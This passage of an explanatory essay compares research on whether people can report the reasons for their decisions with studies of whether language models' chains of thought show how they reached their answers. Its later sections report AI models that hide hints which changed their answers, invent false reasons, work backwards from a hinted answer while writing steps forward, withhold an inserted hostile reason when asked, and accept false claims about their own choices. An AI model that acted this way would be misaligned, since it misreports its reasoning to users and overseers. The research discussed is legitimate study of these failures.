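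Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. For addition, they made 13.3 statements on average, about a third more than students who talked while adding. Russo and colleagues suspect that some of these steps were invented, because anyone looking at a sum can redo it and describe the new attempt instead of the original. They could not count the invented steps because they had no record of the students' original thoughts. Some of the extra statements may have been real steps that students doing the sum aloud were too busy to mention.

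Giving people the file to look at when they explain a decision may not make the explanation more accurate, because they may reason afresh from the file instead of reporting how they decided. A manager who explains a rejection with the CV in front of her will say more than she would from memory, and what she says will fit the CV, but she may be doing some of the reasoning for the first time.

### Six hundred people thinking aloud

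Older think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants because recordings take so long to analyse. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the analysis and recruited 640 people to think aloud and another 60 to work in silence. All the participants played the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. With 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, the player can add the last three and double the result.

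Those who talked solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.067). The talkers were reliably slower, averaging 125 seconds against 118. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people approached them. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a 2011 analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. Russo's results for gambles and additions therefore look like exceptions, but a researcher who wants to be sure that talking doesn't affect a new task still needs a silent group.

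The recordings can explain failures that the answers alone can't. People solved only 20% of the problems that require division. Of the people who got them wrong, 47% never tried dividing anything, as far as their recordings show. Someone who never considers division needs different help from someone who tries it and makes a mistake. The 47% figure depends on a language model's coding of the transcripts, and the model agreed with two human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

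This doesn't show that people said everything they were thinking. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game, even though the software prompted people to say more whenever they went quiet. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) thinks that a stream of speech must always leave out a great deal. He had people go about their lives until a beep sounded, then describe what was in their minds at that moment. They often described several things happening at once, such as an image alongside words, and could take half an hour to describe one second. But this evidence also consists of verbal reports, which nobody can check against the moment itself.

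### A hundred choices between two homes

To check whether a person's account of a decision is true, researchers need evidence of how the person decided that doesn't come from that person's own reports. Comparing one kind of report with another can't show that either is true. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) got this evidence from long runs of choices. Of the 1,144 participants in their five studies, 723 made their own choices and 421 watched someone else's.

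In two of the studies, each person saw 100 pairs of imaginary rental homes and picked one home from each pair. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, people chose between real films described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

The researchers then looked for the set of weights that best explained each person's choices. A weight measures how much an attribute counts, from −1 to 1, and a negative weight means the person prefers less of that attribute. If size has a weight of 0.6 and kitchen quality 0.3, the person will usually choose a much larger home over one with a much better kitchen. The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

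They also worked out how each person combined the attributes. Someone might weigh everything in full, or use one or more of three shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or noting which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. The possible combinations make six methods. Only 40% of participants weighed everything in full, whereas researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did. Those researchers could therefore have judged people wrong about themselves when their own model was mistaken.

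After the last choice, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers measured accuracy by correlating each person's reported weights with the fitted ones. Others have since used the same kind of measure on language models. In a small example with five attributes instead of nine, the fitted weights average 0.16 and the reported weights average 0.18.

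| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Fitted minus average | Reported minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.1408 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.0308 |
| Garden | 0.1 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.0108 |
| Parking | 0 | 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.0128 |
| Traffic | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.36 | −0.28 | 0.1008 |

The products add up to 0.296. The squares of the fourth column add up to 0.372 and those of the fifth to 0.268. The correlation is 0.296 divided by the square root of 0.372 × 0.268, or about 0.94. This person has the general pattern right, although she is slightly wrong about every attribute and wrongly thinks that parking mattered and the garden didn't.

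A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so she would have scored a perfect 1 even if she had reported exactly half of every fitted weight. Morris and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between the reported and fitted weights, which is 0.1 in the example.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average gap between weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
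| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Someone guessing among the six methods would be right about 17% of the time, so people did two to three times better than chance. Still, more than half got some part of their method wrong. They knew which factors mattered to them better than how they had combined those factors.

The researchers also described the home-renting task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On average, the experts predicted that 36% of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly correct. So the experts underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but not how well they know their method.

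### What the observer control rules out

People could have given accurate reports without introspection. A participant might remember that she kept choosing the larger home and conclude that size must have mattered. Or, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, she might rely on the common belief that people care about size.

To test both possibilities, the researchers matched each observer with one of the original participants. The observer saw the same 100 pairs of options, learned after each pair which option the participant had chosen, and clicked on that option. The observer then answered the same questions about how the participant had chosen. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, so any difference in effort should have favoured them.

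The observers still did worse than the participants who had made the choices. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. Observers had the full record of choices and the same general beliefs as everyone else, so these can't fully explain the participants' accuracy. Nisbett and Bellows had found that participants had no such advantage over observers.

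The control can't rule out that people were accurate because they knew their own history, such as a long-standing dislike of small rooms. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they observed in age, race and similar respects. The researchers conclude that introspection is plausible but not proven. A better test would be to influence people's choices in a way they could not have predicted and see whether they report the change.

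If you only want to know why a person chose a home, it hardly matters whether her answer comes from introspection or from knowing herself for a long time. Either way, she could tell the observer something he had failed to learn from 100 of her choices.

### Conditions that favour an accurate report

The participants had several advantages that a hiring manager usually lacks. One was that the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. In a 1977 passage that Hurlburt quotes, Nisbett and Wilson accept that people might be accurate if researchers interrupted a process as it happened, alerted people to attend to it, or coached them in introspection. Every participant was told to pay attention, so the results can't show how much this helped.

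Listing the possible influences must also have helped people report them accurately. The table showed all nine attributes for every choice, and people later rated the same nine. The shoppers in the stocking experiment would have had to think of position themselves. Morris and colleagues could hardly have found an influence like position, because they excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side in more than 80% of the trials. This is a sensible way to remove people who click without reading, but it would also remove a shopper who nearly always took the pair on the right. The researchers accept that people may be less aware of what influences them when nobody sets it out in a table.

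Many participants had little to remember because they relied on a single attribute. About half of those choosing homes did this, and most could say which attribute they had used, which gave them a correlation of 1. This raised the averages slightly. Without these participants, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

Repetition probably made the reports easier too. Ericsson and Simon distrust general questions asked at the end of a long session, though people in this experiment answered them well. Their theory allows for this, because someone who follows the same rule throughout may know the rule without needing to remember any particular choice. But the fitted weights describe a person's policy over 100 choices, assuming that the policy stayed the same. A participant with a correlation of 0.9 could still be wrong about why she chose the 37th home. The experiment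 therefore doesn't show whether people can accurately explain a single decision, such as the one a rejected applicant asks about.

Accuracy also varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, though some of this spread must be noise because each person's score depends on only nine pairs of numbers. The researchers gave participants questionnaires about their self-insight and tests of attention and reasoning, but none of these predicted who would be accurate. A manager's claim to know her own mind is therefore no reason to trust her account over anyone else's. The researchers had also excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited, including some who misunderstood the questions or gave incoherent answers about the direction of their preferences. Including them might well have lowered the sample's accuracy.

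Finally, people have little reason to hide that they want a big kitchen, but Morris and colleagues warn that in choices about other people, participants may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know about them and not say so.

Some of these conditions would be easy to create when hiring. A manager could score each applicant against a written list of the job's requirements while reading the CV, saying aloud what she is looking at. That should produce a better account of her reasons than asking her a week later why she turned someone down. It would work less well for influences that aren't on the list, such as an accent.

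## Do a language model's written steps show how it reached its answer?

People report their reasoning best while they are still doing it. A chain of thought looks like that kind of report, because the model writes its steps before its answer, much as someone multiplying 17 by 45 aloud says "315" before "765". That person could have reached the same result silently, but a model often can't, because the text it writes is part of what it computes with.

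### Working memory or commentary

A language model has a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps per token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later tokens. A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the written tokens as a bottleneck that long calculations have to pass through, and says such calculations are unusually easy to study because the bottleneck consists of ordinary language.

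Suppose somebody changed the line "13 cm" to "14 cm" in the triangle problem from the first section. A model that used that line as working memory would then answer 31 instead of 30.

But the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 appears in many textbooks, and a model may have learned in training that its perimeter is 30. If so, the model would already have its answer before writing the same six lines, and it would write 30 whatever they contained. The two chains of thought could be identical, so a reader couldn't tell which one the model had used to reach its answer.

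Commentary can still be accurate, as the forum post points out. A model might apply Pythagoras' theorem inside its layers and then write out the same steps, correctly describing the computation without having influenced it. Steps that the answer does depend on can also mislead, for example if their wording contains a code that only the model uses. Whether the answer depends on the steps is therefore a separate question from whether the steps are accurate, though researchers often use "faithfulness" for both.

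If a user later asks the model how it got 30, the model generates a new explanation from the conversation so far. This retrospective report can be wrong even if the chain of thought was accurate.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. The complete chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The steps helped more on algebra, raising the model's score from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, it scored 96% with or without them.

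They also planted mistakes in the model's working. In one problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer for the share of all Huhulians who own at least four is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%.

The researchers made two further edits to test whether the steps help for some reason other than their content. When they replaced the steps with rows of dots, the model did no better than with no steps, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit. Rewording the steps made little difference to the model's performance, which counts against a hidden code in the phrasing.

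The forum post objects to the test with planted mistakes. Suppose an experimenter asks you what language most Parisians speak, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You then get your voice back and finish the argument. If you say "French", you are right, but the test counts you as unfaithful because you ignored the reasoning you had just spoken. This objection seems correct for easy questions. A model may ignore a planted mistake because it can answer correctly without the steps, so the result is little evidence of how it uses steps of its own.

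In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and compared easy questions with hard ones. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one written step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

| Questions | Correct answers before any editing | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
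|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors were wrong numbers or operations in the maths problems and false statements in the other two sets, which might explain the difference. The researchers therefore also tested false statements in school maths and wrong numbers in hard arithmetic problems. The false statements misled the model only 6.5% of the time and the wrong numbers 64.5% of the time, so the difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of error.

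Jia and Mu conclude that the answer starts to depend on the steps as tasks get harder. This is plausible for multi-stage arithmetic, where each stage uses the previous result. But a model may also follow a planted error because it lacks the information to correct it. Among the exam subjects, the model followed planted errors most often (53.7%) in "global facts", where there is probably little to work out. A person who has no idea of Peru's population will also accept a figure from someone else.

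### Steps that look alike

Even if an answer depends on the chain as a whole, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change it makes to the chance that the model will end up with its final answer:

importance of a step = chance of that answer just after the step − chance just before it

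To estimate these chances, they stopped the model at each step and let it continue 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark changed nothing. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

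Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored far below the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for this task did fairly well on chains that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on chains that ended in a right one. People might do better, but the researchers didn't test them, and their experiments covered only small models doing maths.

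They also found that many chains were likely to succeed from the first step. For the smallest model, the share of such chains rose from 24% to 61% when its "thinking mode", which makes it write much longer chains, was turned on. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 continuations included newly written steps, so the model may still have needed to write to reach the answer. Someone who always gets long division right on paper has a 100% chance of success before she writes anything, even if she can't do it in her head.

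### Giving the model a hint

Editing tests measure how much a model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. Researchers use hint tests to find out what those steps leave out. They add a cue to a question, identify the answers that the cue changed, and count how often the model mentions the cue in those cases.

The method goes back to a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe. Turpin's group rearranged multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked that position on the next question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

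In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, Claude's figure was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains that omitted the hints were substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving the hints out to save space.

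*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. In one example, a model correctly answers that the Mississippian culture built temple mounds, but it may switch to the Hohokam if the question includes a professor's opinion that they did. In a faithful chain of thought, the model writes that Mississippian seems right but that the professor's choice deserves respect. In an unfaithful one, it asserts that the Hohokam built the mounds without mentioning the professor.

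When the cue was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model did so 7% of the time. The rates were lower for other cues.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
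| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A different answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model gave this as its reason for switching.

Training may explain why reasoning models did better. Developers of ordinary models often use a second model to score whole responses by how much people would like them. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn mainly from rewards for correct final answers, regardless of what the steps contain. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score responses, it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was a substitute for the developers' own scoring models, which are private.

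Rewarding correct answers isn't enough by itself to make a model reliably mention the hints it uses. When Anthropic trained Claude further this way on hard maths and coding problems, the rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. They learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

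Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training type predicted them better than model size did. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than the working and omit most of it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of these acknowledgements.

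### The score depends on the judge

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Some of that gap comes from the judge, usually another language model that classifies each chain by whether it acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 answers that hints had changed.

| Method | All answers | DeepSeek-R1 | Hints that state somebody's opinion |
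|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three models | 82.6% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 53.9% |

The keyword search only checks whether the chain mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A chain that begins "The user thinks it's B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B on other grounds mentions the hint but doesn't use it as a reason. When the hint was an opinion, the panel's method accepted 883 chains that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and rejected only two that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted. The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

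Jia and Mu had similar trouble when they tried to separate models that silently ignored a planted error from models that openly corrected it. The share counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. So they relied on whether the model had followed the error to a wrong answer, which didn't change with the instructions.

So no single percentage measures how faithful DeepSeek-R1 is. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Chua and Evans used the same strict instructions for every model, and the judge is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 59% against 7%.

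### Is leaving out the hint a false account?

A hint test counts a chain as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an account can be incomplete without being false. A model's computation involves too many operations to describe fully in a few sentences. The forum post makes the same argument by comparison with people, since nobody expects a person to list everything that influenced a decision.

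Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models a hint test, and at least 80% of the models' chains failed because they didn't mention the hint. They then put the failed chains through other tests, one of which replaced the chain with three dots. In many of the set-ups this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one set-up in 60%. In those cases the chain had influenced the answer without mentioning the hint. This can happen when a hint leads the model to write an argument for the hinted option, which then pushes the model towards that option. But in most cases replacing the chain didn't change the answer, and a chain that does influence the answer can still omit what shaped it.

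Their other argument is that the hint might turn up if the model wrote more chains. For each question they collected chains that had followed the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention it. If *c* out of *n* chains mention the hint, the chance is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. Suppose 2 chains out of 10 mention the hint and a researcher picks 3. There are 120 ways to pick 3 from 10, and 56 of them avoid both chains that mention it. The chance of finding at least one mention is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

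For Google's Gemma 3 4B, one of the models, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint came close to 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model's single chains were incomplete rather than deceptive. But even a model that rarely mentions the hint is likely to mention it at least once given enough attempts. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally sees one chain, so the 13% is what matters to her. When the hint was in black squares or hidden metadata, extra chains hardly helped.

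The explanation a model writes in place of the hint matters more than the omission itself. A model that wrote "I'm torn between the two and will go with Hohokam" would be leaving out the hint, but one that would have answered Mississippian without the hint, and writes that the Hohokam built the temple mounds, is giving a false reason for its answer.

Researchers can sometimes see from a model's internal computations that its written steps misrepresent its reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a case that Barez and colleagues recount, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The tracing showed that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards to find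 a cosine that would fit. The written steps reversed the order of the reasoning, rather than just leaving part of it out.

### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four criteria, which help to separate these cases:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
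- **Causal dependence:** the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and not on some ulterior factor that the reasoning covers up.
- **Completeness:** the chain includes every important cause of the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the relevant law.

They then apply the criteria to three kinds of failure.

| What the model does | Criteria it violates |
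|---|---|
| Follows a hint and argues for the hinted answer without mentioning it | Causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness |
| Writes that the triangle's longest side is 16 cm, then silently uses the correct 13 cm | Causal relevance, completeness, soundness |
| Uses a memorised shortcut but writes out the textbook method | Completeness |

They call the first failure actively misleading, but say the third gives a partial account that can still be useful once someone has validated it. They concede a good deal to Zaman and Srivastava by treating some incomplete chains as informative. In a brief direct reply, they accept that hint tests can overstate the problem but say that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The degree of danger surely depends on the use. A student checking her homework can tolerate an unmentioned shortcut more easily than a hospital can tolerate a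 hidden influence on a diagnosis.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three criteria, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning exactly would be faithful in the ordinary sense. Barez and colleagues accept this and say that soundness isn't strictly required, yet they also describe the four criteria as jointly necessary.

Part of the concern is how researchers use chains of thought. One study used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about the technique and found that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's actual reasoning to support their methods or safety claims. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

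### Contradictions without a hint

Hint tests and editing tests both interfere with the model, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports an experiment with ordinary questions. Researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a bias towards "yes" or "no" probably decided the answers, though the evidence for this is preliminary.

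The rates reached 13% for some models, but were only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. The same Claude model mentioned hints only 25% of the time. These figures are compatible because the hint test covers only answers that a hint has already changed, while these pairs measure how often one kind of bias affects ordinary questions. Comparing pairs misses any bias that leads to consistent answers. A model that always picked the more famous of two rivers as the longer one would never contradict itself, even if its chains gave false reasons every time.

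### When the user asks afterwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the model worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others did more exact addition at the same time. Together, such processes can produce the sum without carrying, since a rough estimate puts it in the nineties and 6 + 9 fixes the last digit as 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, adding the digits in columns and carrying the one.

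Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chains of thought, but the model gave its explanation after it had answered. The example therefore shows that a model's retrospective report can be false, much as people's can. The model had written no intermediate results to consult, and it gave the description that usually accompanies such sums in human writing.

But models also give false explanations when the cause of their answer is written in their chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected member. For the scientists, this was Einstein, who appeared more than 99% of the time. The researchers inserted a line into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave him out. A hostile version gave hatred of humans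 as the reason, and a plausible one said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

| | Expected item still listed, hostile line | Expected item still listed, plausible line | Model disclosed the hostile reason | Model disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
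| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted lines clearly changed the answers. These questions have no single right answer, so there was less to stop the models from following the lines than there would be in a maths problem. When the models did not mention the line, they gave other explanations, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered chains, including those where the item was still on the list. If every disclosure came from a list without the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate would rise from 35% to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only to about 7% for hostile ones.

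The hostile line had been in the chain of thought, and one reply did mention an "emotionally charged instruction" there. Hao and colleagues also found that internal activity associated with flattery and deception was strong while the models gave their false explanations. This suggests that the omissions were systematic, but it doesn't establish an intention to deceive. In this experiment, anyone who read the chain would have learned the true reason, which the later explanations usually left out.

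### The newest models

Hint tests have become harder to use. In 2025, Anthropic reported in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models did. By the time it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said it no longer had a workable test of faithfulness. That overstated the change, because newer Claude models still switch to wrong answers when a hint points to them, though less often than older ones. The newest models from OpenAI and Google also switch. OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned such hints fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely do.

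Models also mention wrong hints more often than right ones. This may be because a model that receives a right hint can often find a sound argument for the answer, and then it's unclear whether the hint or the argument led the model to its answer.

For most of the newest models, outsiders can apply the test only to a summary of the chain of thought, because the companies withhold the original. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the chain may have omitted it or the summary may have dropped it.

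## How do people and models compare on the same test of self-knowledge?

Most experiments have involved only people or only models, so their results are hard to compare. Nobody can say, for example, whether a shopper who overlooks the position of the stockings knows herself better than a model that omits a professor's hint. But researchers have given versions of two tests to both. In one, people and models report how much weight they gave each factor over a long run of choices. The other is the swap that reveals choice blindness.

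### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing between rental homes, also helped adapt it for language models. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The condos differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100 that set how much it counted for Macbeth. The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights.

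The researchers then had the models choose between new pairs and calculated the weights that best explained the choices, much as in the human study. The calculated weights were close to the random numbers (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87), so the models had learned the preferences. The researchers then described another pair of condos and asked only how heavily the model weighed each attribute. They asked each question in a new conversation, so the models could not see their earlier choices.

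The table shows how well the reported weights matched the weights behind the trained models' choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that common sense could hardly have helped the models, since a character such as Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the bottom row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

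The extra training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what the character would like. Their correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation here. A model that associates Jean Valjean with poverty may choose the cheap cereal for him and also report that price matters, without examining what led to its choice.

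### Setting the models' figures beside people's

Plunkett and colleagues say the trained models come close to the best human result they know of, a correlation of about 0.80. Averages in the human studies ranged from 0.57 for films to 0.86 for homes. But these averages are based on a separate correlation for each person, while each model figure is a single correlation across all 500 weights, five for each of the 100 characters.

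The two methods can give different answers for the same data. Suppose three of Macbeth's weights are −40, 0 and 40 and the model reports −80, 0 and 80, while Thor's are −80, 0 and 80 and the model reports −40, 0 and 40. The correlation for each character is 1, because the reported weights are proportional to the actual ones. Pooling all six weights gives a correlation of 0.8, because the model exaggerated Macbeth's preferences and understated Thor's.

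Pooling the human data gives coefficients of 0.52 to 0.74, which are more comparable to the model figures. GPT-4o starts near the bottom of this range and reaches the top after training in self-report. Its score before training is probably the fairer one to compare with people, since nobody trained the human participants by showing them the correct weights for other decisions. But the participants had some advantages over the model, because they could remember choosing and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose.

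A later experiment found a figure closer to the human averages. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the same kind of choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices followed the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. These are averages over characters, like the human averages over people, but the researchers had chosen the training settings partly because they led to accurate reports. Two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

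None of these model experiments included a comparison with observers who saw every choice, as the human experiment did. The original GPT-4o had seen none of the characters' choices, so outperforming it is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than outperforming those observers. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspected. Training a model to pick low ceilings for Macbeth might simply have made it more likely to write that Macbeth wants low ceilings.

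### Swapped answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the single-author preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the choice blindness trick on people and models making these judgements.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, with a heading that labeled it their choice and a request to justify it. For a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant picked an answer about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other answer, which treats Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

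People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged, compared with 87% in the original experiment with faces. But Wu also compared each written justification with both answers, and those results make people seem less gullible.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
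| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the reasons that fit the swapped answer are clear cases of confabulation. Someone whose reasons fit the original answer may have explained their choice from memory without reading the page closely, and those reasons could be true. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, so some of them may have noticed it and kept quiet. Many participants may also have had no strong preference in the first place, since their choices agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

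Wu then gave 200 pairs to each of fifteen language models. After the model chose an answer and explained its choice, Wu falsely congratulated it on choosing the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false message it praised the same answer as focused and clear.

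Most of the models did far better than the people, but their test was easier. A chatbot receives the whole conversation again with each new message, so the model could reread both answers, their labels and its own explanation. The people saw one answer without a label and couldn't go back. With a transcript, people would probably have caught most of the swaps too.

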